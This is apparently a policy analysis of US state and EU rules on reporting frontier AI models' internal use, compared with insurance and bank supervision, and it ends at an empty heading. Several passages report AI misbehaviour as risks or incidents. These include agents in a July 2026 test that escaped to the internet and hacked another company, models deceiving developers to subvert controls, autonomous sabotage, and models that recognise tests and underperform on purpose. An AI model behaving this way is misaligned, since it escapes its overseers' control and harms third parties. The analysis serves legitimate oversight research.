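California's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the model threshold is based on computing rather than ability, a developer does not have to report on an equally dangerous model that took less computing to train. A state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year.

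The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Like ICP 16, the statute specifies which risks firms must cover.

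A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, and the security of unreleased models. The company must comply with its own framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the plan a company describes.

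The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model, can serve as the report.

The third document covers internal use. Developers submit it confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes.

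Fennick, an invented developer large enough for the law to cover, finishes training a model in January. Its engineers start using the model to write code on 1 February, and the company releases it on 15 April. The transparency report is due by 15 April, not when internal use begins, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. During the ten weeks of internal use before release, the internal-use summary is the only regular report from which the state could learn about the model's risks.

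Gaps of this kind are common. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release, and Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Internal models often have access to security controls and to the systems that train other models, and they may run with fewer safeguards. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards. The agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

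### What "any assessment" leaves open

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

"Any" can be read broadly to cover every assessment the company makes, including an early one with alarming results. It can also be read narrowly, so that the duty applies only if the company has made an assessment. The sentence does not require an assessment, whereas the NAIC Act requires an insurer to conduct an ORSA at least once a year. If Fennick assessed nothing between February and April, it could argue that it had nothing to summarise.

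The framework closes part of this gap because it must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. If Fennick promises in its framework to do an assessment before each major internal launch, skipping one would break the law. The state would have much less to enforce if Fennick promised an assessment only "where appropriate".

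The statute also lets the developer decide what the summary contains. A paragraph might be enough, and the testing behind it could have taken an afternoon or a month. US insurers' filings vary widely in length even with a Guidance Manual, so developers' summaries may vary at least as much without one.

The schedule is flexible too. Fennick could tell the office that it will report every six months, so its first summary might arrive well after the model's release. The statute doesn't expressly allow the office to reject that schedule, although the attorney general could argue in court that the schedule was unreasonable.

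The office must review reports of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to review the internal-use summaries. SB 53 also doesn't let it demand the full assessment or send back poor work. A US insurance commissioner can at least ask for the documents behind an ORSA summary.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents qualify only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious near miss could fall outside this definition and appear only in a quarterly summary, and only if the developer chose to assess it.

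SB 53 is stricter than the NAIC Act, which fines insurers only for filing late. Under SB 53, California can also seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

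### New York: filings to a financial supervisor

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with SB 53 on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From January, large developers will have to produce the same kinds of documents as in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them.

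The rules on filing differ more. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) also sets a three-month cycle for internal-use summaries, but a developer that wants another schedule must get the state's agreement, so Fennick could not move to six months just by sending a letter. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so.

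The filings go to an office inside the New York Department of Financial Services that reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The department also supervises New York's insurers and banks. It testified to state legislators that in one year it cleared a backlog of more than 11,000 filings from its banking and insurance divisions.

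The AI office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is new and separate from those divisions. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Staff elsewhere in the department know how to question a company about its assessment of its own risks, but they are less likely to be able to judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability.

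New York has also adopted some ordinary supervisory tools. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts, but contains no risk assessment. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner after a material change, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it fails to file. Developers also pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law, so the office's funding grows with its work.

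For more serious violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. EconoTimes reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November and had begun hiring.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules as broad. The department could probably use that power to specify what an internal-use summary should contain, much as the Guidance Manual does for insurers. A proposed successor law, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would go further. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

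### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026 and that the California and New York laws don't require audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Large developers will also have to send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a technology vendor's summary, gives 2028 as the start date for these filings too.

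The developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act sets requirements for the auditor's competence and the contents of the audit report, and a 30-day deadline for publication. It also covers the auditor's access and record retention (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Cooley presents this as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair, but the auditor verifies only compliance. Suppose Fennick's framework calls for two days of testing before staff use a new model, and Fennick tests for two days. An auditor could confirm that the company kept its promise without deciding whether two days was enough. The US insurance attestation has the same limit. Still, misleading an outside auditor is harder than submitting misleading summaries through a portal. A company that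 expects an audit also has a reason to keep proper records, though it has a reason to promise less as well.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how they can comply. The Code applies only to companies that sign it, but other providers must still show that they comply with the Act.

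Signatories report on their models to the European AI Office. Delaney and colleagues list some of what these reports must contain, and these requirements are more specific than anything in the US state laws. A developer must describe how it has used the model and how it expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe all its security mitigations. If Fennick used its new model to check the safety of the next one, it would have to include this in the report.

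It is less certain how far the EU rules apply to a model that its developer never releases. The AI Act does not explicitly cover internal use, but the Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The Code also counts a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the framework "arguably" addresses internal use. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

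### What developers write for themselves

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, including ones in February and August 2026. These are closer to an ORSA than anything the state laws require, because they give the company's own argument about how much risk its models pose. One threat the February report covers is a model that autonomously sabotages work inside the company.

Anthropic's own policy sets the schedule for these reports and the terms on which outsiders review them. SB 53 can make such promises legally enforceable, so a company that includes a reporting schedule in the framework it publishes under the Act can face a penalty for missing a report. But the company can change the schedule if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

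OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This ties the assessment to a decision, as a use test does in insurance. It also puts an assessment at the start of internal use, when SB 53 requires no filing.

In their guide, Delaney and colleagues draw on reports like Anthropic's to propose a common format for all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this is safe. The report would examine the model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For Fennick's coding model, evidence about means would include scores on software engineering tests. Evidence about motive would include results from "honeypot"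 tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave. Opportunity would depend on which systems the model can change and who monitors it. The developer would ask the same questions about employees who might steal or misuse the model, but send those answers to regulators in a confidential annex.

The format would make reports easier to compare, but it would not produce a single figure like capital. It is only a recommendation, and parts of it go beyond both the law and current practice.

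### The AI duties beside the Model Act and the ICAAP

| Document | Recipient | Frequency | Who signs or vouches for it | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NAIC ORSA Summary Report** | State insurance commissioner | Up to once a year, on request; groups also file with the lead state | Chief risk officer or equivalent | State analysts and examiners |
| **Bank ICAAP (Britain)** | Prudential Regulation Authority | Updated yearly, or sooner after a relevant change | Board approves it | The supervisor, which can then set a capital add-on |
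| **California internal-use summary** | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Nobody named | None required |
| **New York internal-use summary** | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Nobody named | None required |
| **Illinois audit, from 2028** | Public | Yearly | Independent auditor | The auditor, for compliance |
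| **EU Code model report** | European AI Office | For each covered model | The company, as signatory of the Code | Left to the AI Office |
| **Anthropic risk report** | Public | February and August 2026 | The company | Outsiders, on terms in the company's policy |

The state laws already contain the procedural parts of a self-assessment regime. Developers choose their own methods, report to a public authority more often than insurers do, and face penalties for misleading it. Illinois also requires an outside check, which neither the NAIC Act nor the British ICAAP rules require for every assessment.

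The central parts are weaker or missing. California and New York do not directly require an assessment of internal use, nor do they designate an executive who must vouch for one. Boards have almost no role. SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower rules, under which they normally receive employees' anonymous safety concerns at least once a quarter. A director of Fennick could therefore learn of an engineer's worry about the new model without seeing the company's assessment of that model.

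Requiring a signature would be easy but would achieve little by itself, as the American insurance version shows. Giving the recipient access to the full assessment and a duty to read it would matter more. New York is best placed to do this because it has rule-making power and a department with many staff whose job is to review self-assessments. A consequence for poor work, such as a limit on how a developer uses a model it has not properly tested, would be the hardest part to create by rule and would probably take a new statute.

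## Four views of what an AI version should look like

Proposals to go beyond the existing filing duties differ on who should read a developer's account of its risks, who should check it, and what should happen if the account is poor. Some people want confidential supervision, while others want public reports with outside reviewers. Critics of both think neither would achieve much without a binding standard and the power to stop a release. A recent proposal adapts banking's capital buffers and stress tests. Each view would have changed events that spring for Fennick, the invented developer that began using its new model internally on 1 February and released it on 15 April.

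### Confidential supervision

Wills favours supervision mainly because many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative. A detailed rule written now might restrict harmless work and miss the real danger. Supervisors could watch developers closely while restricting little, then act quickly if the evidence changed. Under Wills's proposal, only companies that submitted to supervision could legally carry out certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

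For this to work, supervisors need both access to information and discretion. Fennick's supervisor might learn in February that the new model was writing code used to train the next one. The supervisor could ask for the test results, attend the meeting where staff discussed them, and delay the April release if the answers were poor. Legislators would not have to foresee the problem. Fennick would also have a reason to volunteer bad news, because supervisors can be more lenient with companies that are open with them.

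Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), limits supervision to cases that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

In a later essay, Bennett builds on this argument and calls for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a permanent team follows each company all year. Bennett finds the full version only in finance and nuclear power, where accidents are very damaging and there are few firms to watch. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important US bank groups. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people in total.

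Such a team would normally start with the company's risk management, then look more closely when something seemed odd, for example by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. It might read records of a model's reasoning or test a version trained without the usual refusals. Companies find it easier to game a report whose contents they can predict than a supervisor who may ask for anything. Whether the team works in the company's office matters much less. Bennett also points out that developers concentrate their safety tests around product releases, although the worst future risks may come from internal use.

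The most serious objection is capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they oversee. Bennett concedes that supervision makes this worse. Supervisors have wide discretion, exercise much of it in secret, and work every day with companies that could hire them for far more pay. Secrecy could also hide unreasonably harsh supervision.

Wills and Bennett propose remedies from banking and nuclear power. Agencies can move supervisors between companies at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw, examine the same issue at several companies at once, and let other organisations review their work. These would probably help, but some reduce the benefit of having dedicated teams. A supervisor who leaves Fennick takes years of knowledge about how the company works, and there are few other developers to supervise next.

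### Public reports and independent reviewers

Supporters of the state transparency laws also started from uncertainty, but they wanted the public to see the evidence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains why the company took this position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear how these risks would appear or how to test for them. An early law could easily have created pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Disclosure would let scientists and the public watch the risks develop, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write narrower rules.

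Transparency requirements were also easier to enact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The resulting laws leave developers to decide what to write about internal use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list covering capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It applies to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. They would put four questions first:

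- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because part of the answer is a number that readers can track over time. If Fennick's experts reviewed 80% of changes in February and 20% in May, an outsider would learn more from that drop than from a page of assurances.

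Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish a general summary and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in internal use. Fennick would therefore have to report in February, when the new model went into use, before the release in April.

Outside reviewers would then check the claims, and there is some evidence that they can. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has also published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

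Critics object that a company can publish a great deal without saying anything useful. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law through a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. A second objection, which Charnock and colleagues accept, is that a company may avoid examining its own practices too closely if it would have to publish what it found.

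They reply that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use their reports against them. This may deter false statements, but it does little about vague ones, as xAI's framework shows. Bullock has a better answer: a federal agency should set minimum standards for the reports and license the auditors. Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of auditors who did poor work.

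### A binding standard and the power to stop a model

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed governments. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

Advocates of mandatory audits before release also argue from competition. A developer that discovers a danger in its own model will lose ground if it delays release and its rivals do not. A standard that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage, but disclosure alone does not. Under a rule that required only disclosure, Fennick could publish an honest report showing that its model was dangerous and release the model the same day.

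#### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, states that "self-assessment is not enough". The framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At least every six months, these companies would publish a report on the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report and access to the company's most capable models, then publish a review that includes any disagreement about the level of risk.

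Anthropic suggests several ways to enforce this. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could allow the agency to act only on a short list of violations: a missing report or evaluation, an unsuitable evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the models pose a significant catastrophic risk despite their safeguards. The agency would not be able to act on its own assessment of the risk.

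This last limit is nearly the opposite of what Wills wants. It would protect Fennick from an official with a grudge. But if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly cleared the model, an agency that spotted the mistake might have no grounds to intervene.

Even so, Anthropic's proposal goes further than some others made around the same time. The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Quartz reports that President Trump asked only for voluntary government access to models before release in his executive order.

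#### The ARI blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government a larger role. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. The regulator would update the standards on a regular cycle and could not accept lower safety margins than before. The rules would apply to companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would cover internal use of models as well as their release.

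ARI separates the question of whether Fennick follows its own framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough. The Illinois audit will examine only the first. Government staff would initially answer both, using model tests and a standing team for each developer like the Federal Reserve's. Accredited private firms might later take over much of the compliance checking, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate.

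Developers would also file confidential reports each quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI would punish knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure by itself. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release for 72 hours, but would have to petition a court within that time to extend the order. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

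The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes parts of this approach. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed private verifiers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. It would also override state laws that add their own duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). ARI summarizes its view of the bill in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

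#### Who would gain from the rules

When Anthropic published its proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one, and a standard based on current best practice will probably resemble what the leaders already do. Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt almost everyone else, and ARI insists that the regulator should not simply adopt industry custom. The thresholds protect today's start-ups but are less help to a growing company that is about to cross them.

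Other critics worry about giving officials any power over releases. Supporters can answer that US officials already use such power without clear rules. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock notes that Anthropic had no due process. A law with set criteria and court review would be better, but it would restrain officials only if they could not still use export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

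### Buffers and stress tests

The other proposals mostly deal with developers one at a time. The 2008 crisis showed bank regulators that examining firms individually can miss a danger building up across many of them, so they added "macro-prudential" rules for the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an equivalent for models that developers use internally.

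Companies and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, who would pass them to expert groups that had already prepared responses. The coordinator could see when the same trick defeated safeguards at two developers, which neither company could see on its own.

The buffers in this proposal are extra safeguards instead of money. Three measures determine how strong they must be.

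**Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is the compute used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level in the industry.

**Cumulative Red-Team Hours** measures the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the testers depend on the company or have limited access to the model.

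**The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, for example during long tasks.

Mehta applies these to an invented research agent that about 400 staff use. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its estimated autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, however, the coordinator uses the top of each estimate's uncertainty range, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier.

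The testing hours look ample until the coordinator weights them.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75, but this agent scores 0.62. The company must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, block it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. These thresholds are illustrative, and a pilot would have to set real ones.

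Requirements would also tighten when capabilities across the industry rose quickly and relax when progress slowed, as some bank buffers rise and fall with credit booms. For stress tests, Mehta suggests exercises with one team attacking and another defending. They might simulate an employee stealing an internal agent, then measure how long the theft goes unnoticed. Unlike a bank's stress tests, these exercises would mainly measure how well people respond.

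The formula measures autonomy against the industry's leader, so nobody's score would change if every developer doubled its agents' autonomy in the same month. The formula would therefore miss the kind of shared build-up the proposal is meant to catch. Mehta's index of industry-wide progress might still detect it, since the index also uses benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests.

Companies could also game the measures. Mehta borrows a remedy from the Basel rules, which stop a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. Developers would have to publish a score based on standard tables beside their own score, so that readers could see any gap.

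Mehta raises the hardest objection, that the buffers could give false assurance. Banks have balance sheets that auditors can check, and central banks can lend to them in a crisis. AI has no equivalent of either, and its capabilities can change within weeks. Mehta calls the measures "estimates layered on estimates", but replies that the proposal copies what bank buffers do without assuming that AI risk works like capital, and that pilots would show whether the measures are any good. That is a sound reason to run a pilot, but a regulator should not yet use these scores to decide whether to allow a release.

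### What they dispute

**Does confidentiality make companies more candid?** Bennett thinks supervisors gain cooperation partly by promising confidentiality. Anthropic wants public reports good enough for an outsider to reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as someone with all the company's information. They disagree partly about whom companies fear. Confidentiality protects Fennick from bad headlines, but not from a supervisor who may delay its model because of what Fennick admits. ARI's promise not to punish truthful disclosure only partly addresses the fear of the supervisor, because the disclosed facts could still justify an emergency order.

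**Can a periodic report keep up?** If Fennick had published a six-monthly risk report in January, the next would be due in July, three months after the release. Anthropic would also require a report on the model at release, but that would come ten weeks after internal use began. Charnock and colleagues would require one in February, and a permanent team might know earlier. But reports triggered by a change depend on the company to notice the change and admit that it matters. Continuous supervision reduces that dependence but costs much more.

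**Can outsiders test the claims?** METR's work shows that skilled outsiders with good access can find faults in a few weeks. Showing that no serious faults remain is much harder, particularly since some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. This difficulty is a problem for any proposal that makes a release depend on an evaluator's approval, and it is probably also a reason to require wide safety margins.

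Wills and the early supporters of transparency think self-assessment is worth having even without a binding standard, because the government learns from it about risks it does not yet understand. ARI thinks a company that defines safety for itself has no real standard to meet. Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot and make it law later. The rules for insurers and banks cannot settle this dispute, because these firms must also hold a legal minimum of capital, while a developer with a poor risk report may have no comparable minimum to meet.

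## Who may read the report: confidentiality and legal privilege

Rivals, hackers, journalists and opposing lawyers would all like to read a company's written account of its own weaknesses. US insurance law keeps the ORSA Summary Report from nearly all of them. Bank supervisors also keep their files secret, but a judge can order them to release some of the contents. California shields AI developers' internal-use summaries from public-records requests but has no special rule for their use in lawsuits.

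### Section 8 of the NAIC Act in a lawsuit

Confidentiality stops an official from passing a document on freely, but a court can usually still order its release. Privilege is a legal ground for refusing such an order. Section 8 of the NAIC Act gives ORSA material both protections. Section 1 justifies this on the grounds that the reports contain trade secrets and that publishing them could harm an insurer competitively, and does not mention candour.

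Pellworth Insurance, a fictional American company, is large enough to file an ORSA Summary Report. After a hurricane it runs short of money and pays Ana Ruiz only half of what it owes her for her house. She sues Pellworth in state court, alleging that it sold her the policy knowing it could not pay after a storm of that size. Her lawyer believes that the latest report contains an estimate of this loss.

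The lawyer first files a request under the state's open-records law, which lets anyone ask for documents that a public agency holds. The insurance department refuses because Section 8 exempts ORSA material. The lawyer then tries a subpoena, the usual way to order someone outside a lawsuit to hand over documents or testify, but Section 8 blocks that too.

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The Act bars discovery of ORSA material in any private civil action, which is a non-criminal suit brought by a private party. It also makes the material inadmissible, so Ruiz could not show the report to a jury even if a department employee leaked it. Her lawyer cannot question the analyst who reviewed it either, because the Act bars the commissioner and anyone who received ORSA material under the commissioner's authority from testifying about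 it in such a case, even willingly.

The commissioner can use the report in a regulatory or legal action, for example to revoke Pellworth's licence, but needs Pellworth's written consent to publish it for any other reason.

The commissioner can also share the report with other financial regulators at home and abroad, members of a supervisory college, the NAIC and outside consultants. Each recipient must agree in writing to keep the report confidential and privileged, and confirm in writing that it has the legal authority to do so. A foreign supervisor might be unable to confirm this if its courts could force it to disclose the report. The NAIC and consultants may not keep the material in a permanent database after they finish their analysis, and must tell the insurer promptly if anyone demands the material. An agreement with a consultant also needs the insurer's written consent, so Pellworth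 could object to a particular expert checking its capital model.

Finally, filing a document does not waive any privilege it already has. Suppose Pellworth's lawyers wrote a memo on how many disputed flood claims the company would probably lose in court, and the commissioner asks for it as support for the storm estimate. Attorney-client privilege protects the memo, but a client who shows legal advice to an outsider usually gives up that protection. Without the no-waiver rule, Pellworth would have to choose between satisfying the commissioner and keeping the memo from Ruiz.

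### Gaps in the insurer's protection

Section 8 covers material in the possession or control of the insurance department. Pellworth has its own copy, and Ruiz's lawyer could argue that the privilege does not cover it. An insurer has a better argument for protecting its own copy under Arkansas's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, which bars discovery of "the information required under this subchapter". In any state, Ruiz can probably still ask for records that Pellworth would have kept without an ORSA, such as its reinsurance contracts, and question its executives about what they knew.

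Judges do not always treat everything in a regulator's file as privileged. In a South Carolina case, an insurer accused a bank of mishandling reinsurance funds, and the bank subpoenaed state regulators for the insurer's financial documents. The judge let the subpoena stand because the state's holding company law did not make all of the documents privileged, according to HarrisMartin's *S.C. Federal Judge Gives Bank Access to Insurer's Non-Privileged Financial Documents* (2017). The holding company law is separate from the ORSA statute, but a similar dispute could arise over a memo that mixes ORSA findings with ordinary examination notes.

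The gap in protection is larger when a lawsuit is brought under federal law. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* explains that federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, even when the records belong to a state regulator. In one case under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a plaintiff wanted the records of West Virginia's bank examiners. State law would have kept them secret, but the court applied the weaker federal privilege and ruled that the plaintiff could have them. If Pellworth's shareholders sued under federal securities law, a court might treat its ORSA report the same way.

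Wisconsin has a less absolute rule for most non-public documents that insurers give their regulator. Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Wisconsin Act 279* (2014) lets a court release them if there is clear and convincing evidence that the public interest substantially outweighs the harm to the insurer and that no alternative to disclosure would suffice. The Act excludes ORSA reports from this rule.

Regulators as well as insurers support the stricter treatment. When the NAIC was drafting confidentiality rules for a new liquidity stress test, ACLI's *Liquidity Scope and Confidentiality revisions to the NAIC Model Holding Company Act* (2020) asked for language consistent with existing protections such as the ORSA's. Texas's insurance department also wanted rules as close as possible to the ORSA version. One clause in the papers, which has no counterpart in Section 8, would have let a commissioner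 publish results in the interest of policyholders, shareholders or the public after hearing the insurer's objections.

### Bank files and the examination privilege

US bank supervisors call their secret material "confidential supervisory information." It includes examination reports, letters to banks, and documents that a bank prepares for its examiners. Federal open-records law exempts it from mandatory disclosure. In private lawsuits, the main protection is the bank examination privilege, which judges developed case by case and Congress has never written into a statute.

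This privilege is narrower than the protection in Section 8. It covers examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but not purely factual material, and a court can override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the regulator, as K&L Gates points out, so the bank cannot defend it alone if the agency does not. WBK describes a class action in which a court ordered a bank to disclose factual examination material after its supervisor declined to intervene. An agency's own secrecy rules also do not determine whether documents are privileged. In a 1993 decision available at Justia, a federal appeals court told the trial court not to rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve's regulations when deciding that question.

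If Pellworth were a bank, Ruiz could therefore try to get the figures in its examination file. She could also ask for any warning the examiners had given about storm losses, arguing that she had no other way to prove what the company knew. Plaintiffs who accused Bank of China of helping to finance terrorism succeeded with a similar argument. According to Mondaq, the judge found good cause because the bank's exchanges with its supervisor might show whether it knew of criticisms of its controls.

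The bank privilege can also fail for reasons unrelated to how important the evidence is. Federal courts generally apply state privilege law to state claims, even when the records belong to a federal agency. In a Kentucky case, a federal judge found that the state did not recognise a privilege for bank examinations, so no such privilege protected the records of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks. The parties settled before the judge ruled on the agencies' request to reconsider.

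A federal statute, section 1828(x) of title 12, has the same effect for banks as the no-waiver rule in Section 8. A bank that shows its lawyers' advice to a supervisor can still withhold it from everyone else. Without the statute, the bank would risk losing the privilege in later private disputes, a risk that Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes. The statute preserves an existing privilege but does not create one for the rest of the bank's file. Bank agencies have also claimed the power to compel banks to hand over privileged advice, but NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this.

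#### Publishing the result in the euro area

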